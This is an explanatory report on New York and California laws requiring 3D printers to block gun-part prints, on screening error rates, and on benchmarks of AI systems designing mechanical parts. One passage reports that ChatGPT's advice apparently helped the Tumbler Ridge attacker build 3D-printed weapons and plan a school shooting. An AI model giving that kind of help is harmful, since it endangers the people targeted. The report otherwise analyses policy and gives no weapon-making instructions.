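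For many owners, a wrongly blocked print is a small problem, perhaps an evening's annoyance and a redesigned bracket. It is more serious for someone waiting for a wheelchair part, or for a small business that has promised a customer delivery on Friday. The harm also depends on whether the owner can find out why the printer blocked the job and get the decision reversed.

### What anyone has measured

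No operator of a screening system appears to have published a false-positive rate. That includes Thingiverse, 3DPrinterOS and Print&Go, which sells 3D GUN'T. When 3DPrinterOS announced its project with Montclair State University, Fabbaloo guessed that catching 90% of gun parts would be "probably pretty good" but said the false-positive rate would also matter.

The closest thing to a measurement of the error rate is Columbia University's benchmark, which used a prototype. The researchers collected 28 conversion devices for one brand of pistol and made altered copies, for a total of about 9,200 shapes. They tested several programs on roughly 4,000 of these and on 1,000 harmless shapes, a mix of scanned everyday objects and mechanical parts. The best program, which matches shapes by calculating how their surfaces would vibrate, missed 2 of the devices and raised no false alarms.

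That is a very good result, and it counts against Stevenson's claim that reliable detection can never work. But the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 0.3%, since at that rate 1,000 independent tests would produce no false alarms about 5% of the time (0.997^1000). Screening a million ordinary files would then produce about 3,000 false flags, and if there were 100 prohibited files among them, only about 3% of flags would be correct.

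For real use, Columbia's researchers want fewer than one false alarm in 10,000 harmless files and fewer than one miss in 1,000 prohibited ones. They say that guaranteeing those rates would take 10 to 100 times more data. By the calculation above, a program would need to check about 30,000 harmless files without a false alarm to support the first target. If it met both targets, about half of its flags would be correct in the million-file example.

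The miss rate applies only to known devices and disguised versions of them, because the test included no others. Columbia says that a genuinely new design would go undetected. Its researchers also see no reason why the methods should behave differently on other regulated parts, given more data. But the methods may behave differently on frames, because people print far more replicas of guns than of conversion devices, and the harmless set as described contains no props or toy guns.

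A convincing test for home printers would include both frames and conversion devices, along with tens of thousands of files that people had printed, including many costume props. Nobody has yet set the error rates a printer would have to meet. Staff of the California Senate Public Safety Committee looked for performance standards in June 2026 and found none, and California's new law depends on a standard that hasn't been written yet, as Morales (2026) reports in *California bill requiring 3D printers to block firearm printing becomes law*.

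## What do the New York and California laws require of printers?

Neither law requires a printer to do anything yet. New York passed the first law of this kind in May 2026, and California followed in September. Both would eventually ban the sale of printers that don't check each job for gun parts. New York's ban has to wait for a group of experts and then for state rules. California's depends on a standard that a private organisation may never write. Neither ban is likely to start before 2029.

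### Letters to printer makers

Before New York had a law, the Manhattan district attorney, Alvin Bragg, tried persuasion. His March 2025 letter singled out Creality because New York police had found that people they investigated for printing illegal weapons used its machines, according to *Creality Under Pressure in NYC DA Fight Against Ghost Guns* (Schwaar, 2025). Creality is one of the world's largest makers of hobby printers, so its machines would turn up often in such investigations even if people printing guns had no preference for them.

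Bragg recommended the Spanish detection software 3D GUN'T and urged Creality to enable similar features by default for every user. He also wanted Creality's user agreement to ban illicit weapons. Other 3D-printing companies also received the letter, according to *Manhattan DA sends warning to ghost gun makers* (Katersky, 2025). The letter had no legal force, and Creality's chief executive had not replied publicly when Schwaar's article appeared that week.

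Prosecutors Against Gun Violence's *20 Prosecutors from Across the U.S. Pen Letter to Major Companies* (2026) describes a June letter in which prosecutors asked Bambu Lab, Creality and Flashforge to put blocking technology on every printer they sell in the United States. The prosecutors wanted safety standards "consistent with New York's landmark legislation", but New York had not written any, so a company that agreed would have had to choose its own software and error rate.

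### What New York's law covers

New York's law applies to more than 3D printers. The New York State Senate's *Firearm prevention technology requirements for three-dimensional printers* (2026) defines a "three-dimensional printer" as any machine that can build an object from a digital design file by adding material, or reshape one by removing material. The definition has no limits on size, price or material, so it would seem to cover machines that print in chocolate. It also includes computer-controlled milling machines, which cut parts out of solid blocks. EFF objected in April 2026 that these milling machines often cost tens of thousands of dollars and that car, aircraft and medical manufacturers depend on them.

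Screening a milling machine is technically different from screening a printer because a printer's G-code traces the object, while a milling machine's G-code traces the material to cut away. A program would need to know the shape of the starting block to work out what will be left. None of the experiments in Section 4 tested this.

The law defines blocking technology as hardware, software or firmware that can keep the printer from starting any job until a detection algorithm has evaluated and cleared the file. If the algorithm runs on a server that the printer can't reach, the printer must therefore refuse every job, including harmless ones.

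The algorithm has to look for guns and for "illegal firearm parts", a term that covers unfinished frames and receivers, major components of a gun, and conversion devices. The law leaves the working group and the agencies to decide how accurate the algorithm must be and how closely a file must resemble a known gun part.

### New York's working group

The state's Division of Criminal Justice Services, its Department of State and the State University of New York must convene the group. The members must include experts in 3D printing, artificial intelligence and digital security, firearms regulation, public safety and consumer product safety. Their main task is to recommend minimum performance standards and safeguards against bypassing the check.

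The deadlines add up to about three years. The group must convene within 90 days of the section's effective date and make its recommendations within another year. The division then has nine months to issue rules, and the sales ban begins a year after that. If the 90 days began when Governor Kathy Hochul signed the law in late May 2026, and the group and the division used all the time allowed, the ban would start in late May 2029. Stevenson also arrives at 2029 in *New York's New 3D Printing Legislation Raises Questions About Feasibility*. If the division issued the rules late, the ban would also start late, because the final year runs from the date the rules are issued.

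The group should have convened by now. The law was due to take effect in mid-June, according to ABC7 New York's *New law for New York aims to stop 3D printed ghost guns* (2026). It is unclear whether this section took effect then or on signing, but more than 90 days have passed since both dates. The state does not appear to have announced a first meeting.

If the group determines that blocking technology is not technologically feasible, the division doesn't have to issue rules until the group decides otherwise, and without rules there is no ban. The suspension has no time limit, so EFF thinks sceptical experts could at best delay the rules until a vendor offered a new product.

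The law doesn't define "technologically feasible", and whether the technology qualifies depends on how much the software has to do. A printer that refuses exact copies of listed files is feasible today, but one that recognises every possible gun part is not. The group could therefore find the technology feasible by requiring the software to do very little.

### The state library of gun files

New York may also build a library of gun files for developers to use. The division can add new designs as they appear and scans of guns that police have seized. The scans would be particularly useful because police may recover a gun without finding its file. They could also help show how many seized guns follow well-known designs, a figure which the argument in Section 4 needs but lacks.

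The library would be an unusually complete collection of the files that the state is trying to suppress. The division must give printer manufacturers, experienced software vendors and certain experts access to it, but forbid them to share its contents. The risk of a leak grows with the number of companies that have access. Companies could reduce that risk by keeping the files on their own secure systems and putting only fingerprints or shape measurements in the printers.

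### The sales ban

A separate section, the New York State Senate's *Three-dimensional printers* (2026), contains the ban. Once it takes effect, nobody may sell or deliver a printer in the state unless it has blocking technology. The attorney general can sue to stop a seller and recover money, and anyone harmed by a violation can also sue. Only a "gun industry member" faces the additional penalty of $5,000 for each product. Whether an ordinary electronics shop would owe it depends on how another part of state law defines that term.

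Only people and companies with both a state gunsmith licence and a federal firearms licence could buy a machine that doesn't check for gun parts, and the attorney general has to approve each purchase in writing. An aircraft manufacturer would therefore need a milling machine that does check. The exemption makes sense for lawful gunmakers, and EFF had complained that the April draft lacked it. Lawmakers also dropped that draft's requirement to sell and deliver every machine face to face, which would have ended online sales.

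Owners can keep the printers they have, but the sales ban has no exception for used ones. Someone in Buffalo who sold a neighbour an old printer without blocking technology after the ban began would apparently break the law.

### California's chain of conditions

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's bill, AB 2047, on 26 September 2026, as the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom signs new bills to further prevent gun violence* (2026) records. Its ban depends on ASTM International, formerly the American Society for Testing and Materials, a private organisation whose committees write technical standards. The enrolled text, which is the version that both houses passed, is in GovBuddy's *AB 2047* (2026). The process works like this:

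- From 1 July 2027 at the latest, the state's Department of Justice checks every quarter whether ASTM has published a standard for equipping printers with blocking technology.
- If it has, and the standard demonstrates that the technology is feasible, the department has 24 months to publish guidance or regulations with minimum performance standards.
- One year after that, it becomes unlawful to sell a printer in California that doesn't meet them.
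- If ASTM has published nothing by 1 July 2029, the department no longer has to check.

The latest date a ban could start is 1 July 2032. This would happen if ASTM published a standard in June 2029 and the department approved it on 1 July, the last day on which it must look for one. The department would then have until 1 July 2031 to publish its guidance, and the ban would start a year later. If a suitable standard existed at the first required check in July 2027, the same steps would lead to a ban by 1 July 2030.

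The 2032 date depends on the department meeting its deadlines and on ASTM publishing either a suitable standard or none. If ASTM published a standard that did not demonstrate feasibility, the quarterly checks would apparently continue after 2029, and a better standard could still lead to a ban later.

California's department may borrow from another state's standards, such as New York's, when it writes its guidance, but it can't start without an ASTM standard. If New York issues its rules by mid-2028, ASTM would have about a year to adapt them before California's deadline.

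ASTM does not appear to have announced any work on the subject. ASTM International's *F42 Fact Sheet 2025* (2025) lists the subcommittees of its committee on additive manufacturing, the industry's term for 3D printing. They cover areas including test methods, design, materials and data, and none is devoted to preventing misuse. The test-methods subcommittee might be well suited to writing a standard based on a benchmark like Columbia University's. But ASTM relies on volunteers, many of them from industry, and a printer maker that opposes the ban has a good reason not to volunteer. California may never have a ban if no standard exists by July 2029.

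### What California took out

The version of AB 2047 that the legislature considered in June 2026 was much tougher. It had a fixed start date and did not depend on ASTM, according to the summary in the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 2047* (2026).

| | California, June draft | California, as enacted | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the standard | Department of Justice, by September 2028 | Department of Justice, only after ASTM publishes a suitable standard | State agencies, after the working group reports |
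| Start of the sales ban | 1 December 2029 | One year after guidance; 1 July 2032 on the slowest timetable | One year after rules; about mid-2029 if everyone uses the full time |
| Error rates | Department must set acceptable false-positive and false-negative rates | Unspecified "minimum performance standards" | Unspecified "minimum performance standards" |
| Proof of compliance | Manufacturer's attestation for each model, and a public list | Department may require self-certification | Left to the rules |
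| Civil penalty | Up to $25,000 per violation | None in the text | $5,000 per product for gun industry members |
| Disabling the check | Misdemeanour if the person intends to make guns | No offence | No offence in the two printer sections |
| Main exemptions | Law enforcement, some industrial firms, prop studios | Printers used only to make entertainment props | Licensed gunsmiths |

Successive versions in CalMatters' *AB 2047* (2026) suggest that the July amendments removed the misdemeanour and that the ASTM condition replaced the fixed dates on 17 August. At first, the August text still required manufacturers to attest that each printer worked. By the end of the month, the department could choose whether to require this.

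The most important provision dropped from the June draft is probably the requirement to set error rates. The department would have had to decide how many harmless jobs a printer may refuse, which is the figure that matters most to ordinary owners. The draft also prohibited the department from demanding a false-negative rate of zero, so a product would not have been considered a failure for missing one gun part. The department can still adopt both rules, but it doesn't have to.

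Enforcement is also weaker, because the enacted law makes selling an unscreened printer unlawful but doesn't specify a penalty or say who may sue. Government lawyers might be able to enforce it through California's general unfair competition law, which lets them sue businesses over unlawful practices.

The ban in California's enacted law, AB 2047, is narrower than New York's because it covers guns, including frames and receivers, and conversion devices, but not New York's broader category of "major components". California law treats milling machines separately from 3D printers, so AB 2047 doesn't seem to apply to them. *California's new 3D printer law targets gun-making technology* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that existing machines will be exempt, which is true for people who keep them. The June draft also let owners resell printers they had bought before the state published its list, but the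 enacted text has no such exception.

### Washington's bill and the courts

Washington State considered a stricter bill, HB 2321, but did not pass it. The bill would have applied from July 2027, without waiting for a working group or outside standard. It would have required the attorney general to build a database of prohibited files and update it at least once a year, and required printers to accept jobs only from authorised slicers, according to Fabbaloo's *Washington Bill Would Require Weapon-Blocking Software in 3D Printers*. The Washington State Legislature's *HB 2321* (2026) shows that the bill went to a House committee on 12 January 2026 and never left it. BillTrack50's *WA HB2321* (2026) lists it as dead on 12 March. A separate proposal, HB 2320, did advance, according to Stevenson's *HB 2320 Advances in Washington While Broader 3D Printer Control Bill Stalls*.

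It is unclear whether anyone has challenged the New York or California printer law in court. A challenger might struggle to show harm, since no one has to install anything yet.

The California Rifle & Pistol Association told legislators that AB 2047 raised serious Second Amendment concerns under the Supreme Court's 2022 *Bruen* decision, which requires gun regulations to fit the country's historical tradition. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis, the bill carried little constitutional risk because it restricts the commercial sale of machines, not guns.

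The committee was less sure about the First Amendment. Forcing a manufacturer to include particular software might count as compelled speech if courts treat that software as expressive. The committee considered the software arguably functional, since its purpose is to tell a printer what to print. The Third Circuit's approach to gun files in February 2026 supports that view. But the committee also called placing a limiting device on a machine with many lawful uses "a new step".

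### Why banknotes are easier

Colour copiers are a precedent for blocking prohibited prints. Many banknotes carry a pattern of small rings, and many copiers will not copy a page if they detect it. Most owners never notice this restriction, which shows that manufacturers can block one kind of job on a general-purpose machine without much inconvenience to other users.

Central banks put a pattern on their notes so that machines could find it. It hardly ever appears on anything else by accident, so false alarms are rare. Gun parts carry no such mark, and the people who design printable guns have no reason to add one. EFF also notes that guns aren't a highly specific design like paper currency. A forger can't change a note's design much because the forgery has to look real, but a gun part's design can change as long as the part still works.

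The printer industry also differs from the copier industry. A few large companies make most colour copiers, and hardly any owners replace the software. Schwaar counts hundreds of companies that make desktop 3D printers, and many of those machines run open-source software, which anyone may change. The copier precedent is most useful for exact copies of popular gun files, because a library of those files can partly substitute for the missing mark.

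### The case for checking at the printer

Everytown, which sponsored AB 2047, argues that California's earlier laws could only prohibit and deter, while a check in the printer acts before a gun is made. It cites recent police cases as evidence. In one, officers found 35 conversion devices in the home of a man on probation for domestic violence, with his printer still running in a closet. Everytown's *California Legislature Passes Groundbreaking Legislation to Stop 3D-Printed Guns* (2026) includes the case of an 18-year-old in San Jose who had two printers and 27 finished or nearly finished guns in a bedroom.

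These cases support the choice of target, because the printing happened in private homes. They are less helpful for judging how much a sales ban would achieve, because someone who makes 27 guns has a strong reason to keep an older printer.

Old printers would also delay a ban's effect on everyone else. If New York's ban started in mid-2029 and owners replaced one in five of the remaining old printers each year, about half would still be in use in mid-2032 (0.8³ = 51%). The replacement rate is a guess, but even a much faster one would leave many unscreened printers in use for a while.

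Makers object in principle to regulating a tool. One maker quoted in Techdirt's *New York's New 3D Printing Law, As Written, Is Extremely Harmful* points out that nobody requires table saws to scan wood for weapon shapes. The best reply is that a printer with a tested file can replace much of the skill that a table saw leaves to its user. Justice Neil Gorsuch made a similar observation in the Supreme Court's 2025 ghost-gun decision, writing that when Congress passed the Gun Control Act in 1968, the equipment, materials and designs cost too much for individuals to make guns practically or reliably at home.

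Supporters disagree about whether the technology works. Everytown told the California legislature that it already exists. In ABC News' *Some people are making guns with 3D printers* (2026), Julian Chultarsky of Physna, an Ohio company that makes geometric search software, says such search is mature and ready for this use. Bill Decker's Association of 3D Printing supports both states' measures, but Decker says "it's not going to work" and calls the legislation more of a political statement.

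Everytown's aims have become more modest. In its 2025 policy paper, Everytown called for regulation that would make it "impossible" to print a gun. The June draft of the bill it sponsored took the more defensible position that some gun parts would get through.

### Who sees the file

EFF also objects that scanning could let a printer maker see what its customers print. Neither state's law limits what data a company may collect or how long it may keep that data. New York's list of subjects for the working group includes circumvention but not privacy, and EFF noted in July that the group is not required to work in public.

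Neither law requires the file to leave the owner's home. A slicer could check it on the owner's computer and send nothing out. New York defines the detection algorithm as a "software service", which may suggest a company's server but doesn't require one. California's enacted text uses the term "detection algorithm" without defining it.

Checking files locally would address much of the privacy objection, but an offline printer would miss designs added since its last update. Neither state has yet decided whether to accept that gap or to allow checks on a server and prohibit the company from keeping the files.

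### Software that owners can change

A check that runs on the owner's computer or printer is useful only until the owner removes it. In *3D Printer Surveillance*, Schneier (2026) accepts the goal of New York's proposal but expects the proposal to fail for the same reason as digital rights management (DRM), software meant to stop people from copying films and books. Both are attempts to stop a general-purpose computer from doing one specific thing while its owner has full control of it.

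The June draft in California shows how a manufacturer might respond. It described three designs:

- **A check in the firmware.** The printer examines all the G-code it receives. Owners can use any slicer, but the printer has to do the harder job of analysing G-code.
- **A check in a single slicer.** The slicer examines the mesh, which is easier, and the printer refuses G-code from anywhere else. Owners lose their choice of software.
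- **A handshake.** The printer accepts a job only after an electronic exchange confirms that approved software has checked it. The draft mentioned this as a way to remain compatible with open-source systems, provided that it was just as hard to defeat.

Each design requires the manufacturer to lock something that owners of open-source printers can now change. EFF warns that large companies could use the lock to keep customers on their own software and shut out smaller competitors. The handshake might allow several slicers, but someone would have to approve each one. A hobbyist who changed a slicer's code to get smoother prints might have to ask for approval again.

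Supporters can answer that the comparison with DRM is incomplete. Once one person removes the protection from a film, everyone else can watch the copy without changing any software, but anyone who wants to remove a printer's check has to alter that printer, even if someone else has already written the code. Many casual users won't bother. But people who already modify their printers make this kind of change routinely, and the enacted laws don't make it an offence.

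The laws may affect printers sold well beyond the two states. EFF expects manufacturers to build one version that satisfies New York and sell it everywhere, and the prosecutors asked three companies in their letter to do roughly that across the United States. Large manufacturers could spread the cost over millions of machines, but a small company that sells open-source kits might find it cheaper to stop shipping to New York.

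## What can generative AI design today?

The best AI systems can now design many single mechanical parts to exact dimensions, often in under an hour. They can also design some simple working mechanisms, but they still often fail when several parts have to fit together and move. No police force, court or AI laboratory appears to have documented a case in which AI designed a working weapon part. The closest example is a demonstration by a gun-rights activist in October 2026.

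How soon AI designs become a problem for screening depends on whether AI can produce parts that work, not just look right.

### Shapes and construction steps

Some systems generate a mesh directly from a photograph or a sentence. Developers train them on large collections of 3D objects, so they can estimate the shape of a chair's far side from a picture of its front. The results suit figurines and game characters. According to *AI CAD Models Approach 100% Accuracy on BenchCAD Benchmark* (Stevenson, 2026), early systems of this kind produced "basically a shape" with inevitably wrong dimensions, so engineers couldn't use the output for mechanical parts. The dimensions were wrong partly because a photograph rarely shows how big an object is.

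Other systems generate the steps for building the object. A language model writes a short program, often in Python with the CadQuery library, and CAD software runs it to produce a solid. The dimensions stay editable, as in an ordinary CAD model.

Language models are good at this partly because they were trained on a lot of Python. In *Text2CAD-Bench*, Wang, Meng and colleagues (2026) asked several models to describe the same objects in an older, more specialised command language. On the simplest shapes, one model, DeepSeek-V3.2, failed 13% of the time in Python and 67% of the time in the command language.

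An AI agent can also operate CAD software with a mouse and keyboard, but this has worked less well. *CADWorld* (Dong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested seven agents on 200 tasks in FreeCAD, a free CAD program. The best agent completed 17.5% of them, compared with 87.0% for human experts. The tasks included assembly, stress analysis and technical drawing, so the score doesn't measure only the ability to model parts.

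### Why small errors in size matter

For a hinge that turns on a 4 mm steel pin, the designer might make the hole 4.2 mm wide so that the pin can turn without wobbling. A hole that comes out 5% too small measures 3.99 mm, so the pin won't go in, while one that comes out 5% too large doubles the gap and leaves the hinge loose. Scaling up the whole mesh helps only if every other dimension is wrong by the same proportion.

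Parts that carry weight are also sensitive to thickness. For a flat arm of thickness t, the bending stress under a given load is proportional to 1/t² and the sag to 1/t³. If the arm of a shelf bracket should be 4 mm thick but comes out at 3.5 mm, the stress rises by 31% and the sag by 49%, though the two brackets would look much the same in a picture.

A generative model that writes a CAD program can specify exact dimensions, but those dimensions may be wrong. *CADEngBench* (Singh, Dubey and Amador Herrera, 2026) describes a generated part with a flange (a projecting rim) whose radius the user could adjust. The program had wrongly tied two other dimensions to that radius. At the smallest radius setting, the calculated stress was 3.43 megapascals, about three times the 1.15 megapascals in a correctly designed part.

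### How a model writes and corrects a bracket

Suppose someone asks a language model to design the L-shaped bracket from Section 1 (60 mm long, 40 mm high and 4 mm thick, with two 5 mm holes) with a width of 20 mm. The model writes a program that takes the same steps as a human designer, from drawing the L to rounding the inner corner.

The model then runs the program. If the rounding radius is too large for a corner, for example, the CAD software may stop with an error. The model reads the error message, chooses a smaller radius and runs the program again. Wang and colleagues allowed three such retries.

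A program can also run without errors and produce the wrong bracket. If it cuts the second hole in the wrong direction, the cut passes through empty air and removes nothing. The model can catch this by checking the volume. Before the program rounds the corner, the L should contain (60 × 4 + 36 × 4) × 20 = 7,680 cubic millimetres. Each hole removes π × 2.5² × 4, or about 79, which leaves 7,523. If the measured volume is 7,601, one hole is missing. The model can also render the bracket from several sides and examine the pictures. It then corrects the faulty line, repeats the measurements and exports a file for printing.

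Zou, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the CAD Capabilities of General-Purpose AI Models*, observed this process in GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model that has since had a successor. Astra averaged four rounds across 12 tasks that began with a written description. Its corrections often helped, but errors tended to rise and fall from one round to the next because fixing one feature could spoil another.

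Checking a shape also requires some understanding of what it is for. Given a list of ten kinds of part, Astra correctly identified all 12 models that Zou and colleagues showed it. Without the list or web search, it mistook a quick-release hose coupling for a one-way valve, because it identified a valve mechanism inside the coupling and treated that as the purpose of the whole object.

People outside laboratories can use this method too. *Design physical products with AI*, by earthtojake, is the home page of a free, open-source tool that lets ordinary coding agents produce printable files.

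### What the benchmarks measure

The easiest test of a program is whether it produces a valid solid, meaning a closed object that other software can use, but passing shows very little about whether the object is the right one. DeepCAD, which learned sequences of drawing and extruding steps from 178,000 CAD models, and its successor Text2CAD are now mainly of historical interest. In Wang's tests, Text2CAD nearly always produced something valid, but the results barely overlapped with the requested shapes. Singh and colleagues found a similar gap with eight newer AI models, each given one try per task. Of 2,400 programs, 1,030 produced valid solids, and only 432 of those met all the stated requirements.

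Shape overlap is the volume that the result and a reference model share, divided by the volume they occupy together, so identical objects score 1. A bracket with no screw holes would score 7,523/7,680, or 0.98, although nobody could screw it to a wall. Another common measure is the average distance between the two surfaces. Wang and colleagues scale both objects to the same size before calculating it, so a bracket twice as big as requested loses no points.

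*Parametric CAD Bench v3* (Chen, Xia and Mao, 2026) uses a stricter test. It gives each part a geometry score, g, and a score for its specified dimensions, s, both between 0 and 1. A part gets full marks for volume if it is within 0.1% of the reference and none if it is off by 1% or more. The bracket without holes is about 2% off, so it would get none. Most specified dimensions must be within 1%, which for a 5 mm hole means 0.05 mm. The final score is 2gs/(g + s), or zero if either g or s is zero, so a roughly correct shape can't make up for wrong dimensions.

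### How well AI designs single parts

Chen and colleagues tested 13 combinations of model and agent software on 100 tasks in September 2026. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest average score, 61%, followed by GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 at 57% each. These averages include partial credit, so they don't mean that 61% of the parts were right. Across all 13 systems, 30% of attempts scored zero. On 85 of the 100 tasks, no system earned a perfect score.

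The results varied widely with the kind of task. Opus 5.5 averaged 85% when it rebuilt parts from engineering drawings, up from 63% for the previous version, Opus 5. Opus 5.5 averaged 51% when it worked from written descriptions and scored 40% on tasks that asked for a part and then a modified version of it. The drawings and descriptions were of different parts, so the gap between those two scores may have more to do with the parts than with the form of the request.

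A model that succeeds on one difficult part may fail on the next, and a similar model may fail on the same part. On a flat plate with 18 openings and 86 specified dimensions, Fable 5.1 scored 0.999. Opus 5.5, run with the same agent software, scored zero because the checker found 12 of the dimensions wrong or couldn't locate them.

Some of these scores may be too low. The software can deduct points from a part with exactly the right shape if the agent built it differently from the reference, even though that difference doesn't matter to someone who only wants to print the part.

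Astra's run of all 100 tasks cost only about $318, or roughly $3 each, and took an average of 14 minutes per task. Astra took longer on the harder jobs set by Zou and colleagues, needing 42 minutes on average for simple designs from text and over an hour and a half for complex ones.

All 12 of those designs met the requirements on the checklist, and 11 were valid solids. But some had gaps where pieces should have joined, or moving parts with nothing to drive them, because the checklist didn't cover those points. Astra also had trouble with smooth curved surfaces, which it sometimes replaced with flat steps.

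An editable design is useful only if the rest of the part adjusts correctly when someone changes one feature. Zou and colleagues gave Astra 11 finished shapes and asked for editable versions. Six of the versions passed the first validity checks. The researchers then made 60 changes to those six, and 52 of the changes worked. In one failure, making a housing deeper closed its holes.

Newer models are probably better than these results suggest. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November 2026, after the tests by Chen and by Zou. *BenchCAD’s Latest Score Suggests a Very Fast AI-CAD Future* (Stevenson, 2026) reports that it scored 0.835 on version 2.1 of BenchCAD, another test of AI design, compared with 0.444 for Fable 5.1 in the same setup. Fable 5.2 scored 0.754 with BenchCAD's standard software. Some of the test's 100 cases are about wiring circuit boards, so the improvement isn't only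 in mechanical design.

BenchCAD reports that version 1.0 of its benchmark has 17,900 parts and measures shape overlap. By September 2026, the leading systems were approaching full marks. Version 2.0, released that October to keep up with them, added assemblies and tasks based on dimensioned drawings.

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) also describes three working electronic devices that Fable 5.2 designed from scratch. According to Stevenson, they were a speakerphone, a voice-assistant hub and a handheld virtual pet, and the model designed printable cases for them. The cases are a better test of fit than a bracket on its own because they had to fit around circuit boards, but they don't have to bear much load.

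### Mechanisms with several parts

A mechanism can jam even when each part has the right shape. The software has to work out which surfaces touch, how each part may move and what happens when the mechanism is used more than once. In *Agent-Aided Design for Dynamic CAD Models*, Adler, Russo and Cafarella (April 2026) wrote that no existing system that designed by trial and correction could build complex assemblies with moving parts. They gave their own agent better tools for checking how parts move. *ASSEMCAD* (July 2026) describes a system that first lists the parts, their connections and their permitted movements, then uses ordinary software to check the finished assembly for collisions.

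By October, the best models could design a good number of mechanisms that worked, at least in simulation. *Can It Actually Work?* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 46 design tasks, including clamps, a mechanical alarm clock and a coin sorter. Each model had up to three hours per task to design, test and revise. A design passed only if it performed every required function in a physics simulation and its parts didn't run into one another.

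| Difficulty | Tasks | Claude Fable 5.1 | GPT-6 Astra | Grok 4.6 | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 11 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 8 |
| Medium | 20 | 18 | 12 | 10 | 6 |
| High | 15 | 5 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| All | 46 | 32 | 22 | 19 | 14 |

The researchers' difficulty grades only partly predicted how well the models did. All four models built a working rack-and-pinion gate, but none had a recorded pass on a hinged toolbox, which had the lowest difficulty grade in every category. All four did worst on tasks that depended on contact between parts, such as gripping and releasing.

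Grok did considerably better with more attempts. When it had up to eight tries at each task and could consult its earlier work, it solved 36 tasks, including six that no model had solved in a single attempt.

The test software made an even bigger difference. With only a list of requirements, Astra solved 1 of the 46 tasks and Grok solved 3. With access to a simulator, they solved 8 and 10. They solved 22 and 19 only with the researchers' full system, which tested each required function and reported what went wrong. Someone who simply asks a chatbot for a mechanism will probably get results closer to the first than the last.

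One of Fable's designs shows why the reports helped. Fable built a gripper that could pick up and hold an object, so it would have passed a test with only one grasp. In a longer test, the object tipped over when the gripper let go, and the second grasp missed it and registered no force. The test required 10 newtons. Fable widened the gripping pads and the support under the object, and the second grasp then reached 14.4 newtons.

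The models relied on these measurements much more than on pictures. Astra still solved 20 tasks when it could not view images of its own designs.

A design that passes in simulation may not work when printed. The simulator treats parts mainly as rigid bodies, so a lever that would snap in use could still pass. It also approximates friction, and small printing errors can make a sliding part stick. Zhang and colleagues printed and operated several of the designs as examples, including a two-digit counter and a gravity-powered timer, but did not measure how often printed designs work.

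Another possible weakness is that an agent running on Astra set up their final tests, including those of Astra's own designs. This could have favoured Astra, but Fable still did much better.

Fitting parts together from drawings has also proved difficult. In three of the tasks from Zou and colleagues, Astra had to model a set of parts that belonged together. One set could be assembled, one had overlapping parts, and one couldn't be fully assembled.

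Strength requires separate tests, for which engineers use finite-element analysis. This method divides a part into many small pieces and calculates the stress in each. *Self-Improving CAD Generation Agents with Finite Element Analysis as Feedback* (2026) introduces 50 design tasks with pass-or-fail checks based on this analysis and studies agents that use the results to revise their designs. Singh and colleagues also used finite-element analysis, but only for steady loads. The calculations are less reliable for printed plastic, which is usually weaker between its layers than along them.

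None of these benchmarks appears to include a weapon. A printed gun frame has to both fit factory-made parts and survive repeated shocks, so high scores on single parts don't show that AI can design one, and the mechanism scores suggest that it would often fail. But the models tested already have successors, and the New York and California printer bans are still years away. Anyone writing a standard for those bans should expect much better design software by the time the bans start.

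### Has AI helped to design a weapon part?

Cody Wilson, the founder of the gun-file publisher Defense Distributed, made the clearest claim in October 2026, when he presented an "AI that can generate guns" (Hawking, 2026, *Notorious 3D-Printed Gun Activist Debuts 'AI That Can Generate Guns'*). Tom's Hardware's *Gun-rights activist unveils world's first 'AI-made' 3D-printed firearm* puts "AI-made" in quotation marks.

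Life.ru's *Американец распечатал на 3D-принтере стреляющий пистолет, созданный нейросетью* (2026) reports that a journalist from The Verge watched a test in which the 3D-printed pistol misfired once and then fired two shots. The headline says a neural network created the gun, but the article's summary says only that AI helped with the design.

The shots are reasonable evidence that the pistol could fire, at least twice, but they don't show how much of it the AI designed. Wilson's company already knew how to design printed guns, and it has an interest in showing that controls on files are pointless. To judge the claim, an outsider would need the system's records, a list of the changes people made, and a comparison with designs the company already had. If the AI mainly adapted an existing gun, the result might still resemble a file in a screener's library.

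In another case, AI may have helped someone make guns without designing any part of them. Armed with Reason (2026), in the gun violence newsletter *GVPanorama*, summarises a Mother Jones investigation into the shooting at Tumbler Ridge Secondary School in Canada. According to the summary, advice from ChatGPT helped the attacker build 3D-printed weapons and plan the attack. Armed with Reason doesn't mention ChatGPT producing a design file. If someone uses AI only for help with printing a known design, screening software could still recognise the file.

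Liu and colleagues generated meshes of gun parts from photographs for the filter tests in Section 4. Those tests measured whether software could recognise the shapes, but a mesh that looks like a gun part may not work as one.

The lack of police and court cases is weak evidence that nobody has done this. Most of these tools are new, and investigations take time. Neither a printed part nor an STL file shows whether a person or an AI system designed it, so police would usually learn of an AI system's role only from the suspect, the suspect's computer or the company that ran the system.

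## Which checks still work when there is no earlier file to match?

Hash matching cannot catch a new design. Geometry matching and classifiers may still catch one if it resembles older designs. Checks on the customer work about as well as before, because they don't depend on the design. The difficulty of screening a part depends much more on how different its design is from those the screener already has than on whether a person or an AI system drew it.

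### Four distances from a known file

The shelf bracket from Section 1 can illustrate four kinds of design file. Someone who downloads a published bracket and prints it unchanged has an exact copy. Someone who widens the screw holes first has an edited copy. Someone who has never seen the file might draw another L-shaped bracket for the same shelf, which is a new design of a familiar part. Or they might hang the shelf from printed ceiling hooks, which do the bracket's job but look nothing like it, and so are a new design of an unfamiliar kind.

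A new gun-part design may be a familiar part drawn from scratch, such as a frame for a common pistol, or an unfamiliar kind of part, such as a mechanism that nobody has used in a gun before.

| Check | Exact copy | Edited copy | New design of a familiar part | New design of an unfamiliar kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hash matching | Catches it, because the fingerprint is the same | Misses it, because any change gives a new fingerprint | Misses it, because no list contains the file | Misses it, for the same reason |
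| Geometry matching | Catches it | Usually catches it, because most of the shape survives | Catches it only if it happens to be close to a known part | Misses it, except by luck |
| Trained classifier | Catches it | Usually catches it | May catch it, if such parts share features that the program has learned | Probably misses it, because it had no similar examples to learn from |
| Human review | Catches it if the reviewer knows the part | Catches it if the reviewer knows the part | Often catches a frame, less often a small part | Catches it only if the reviewer can work out what the part does |
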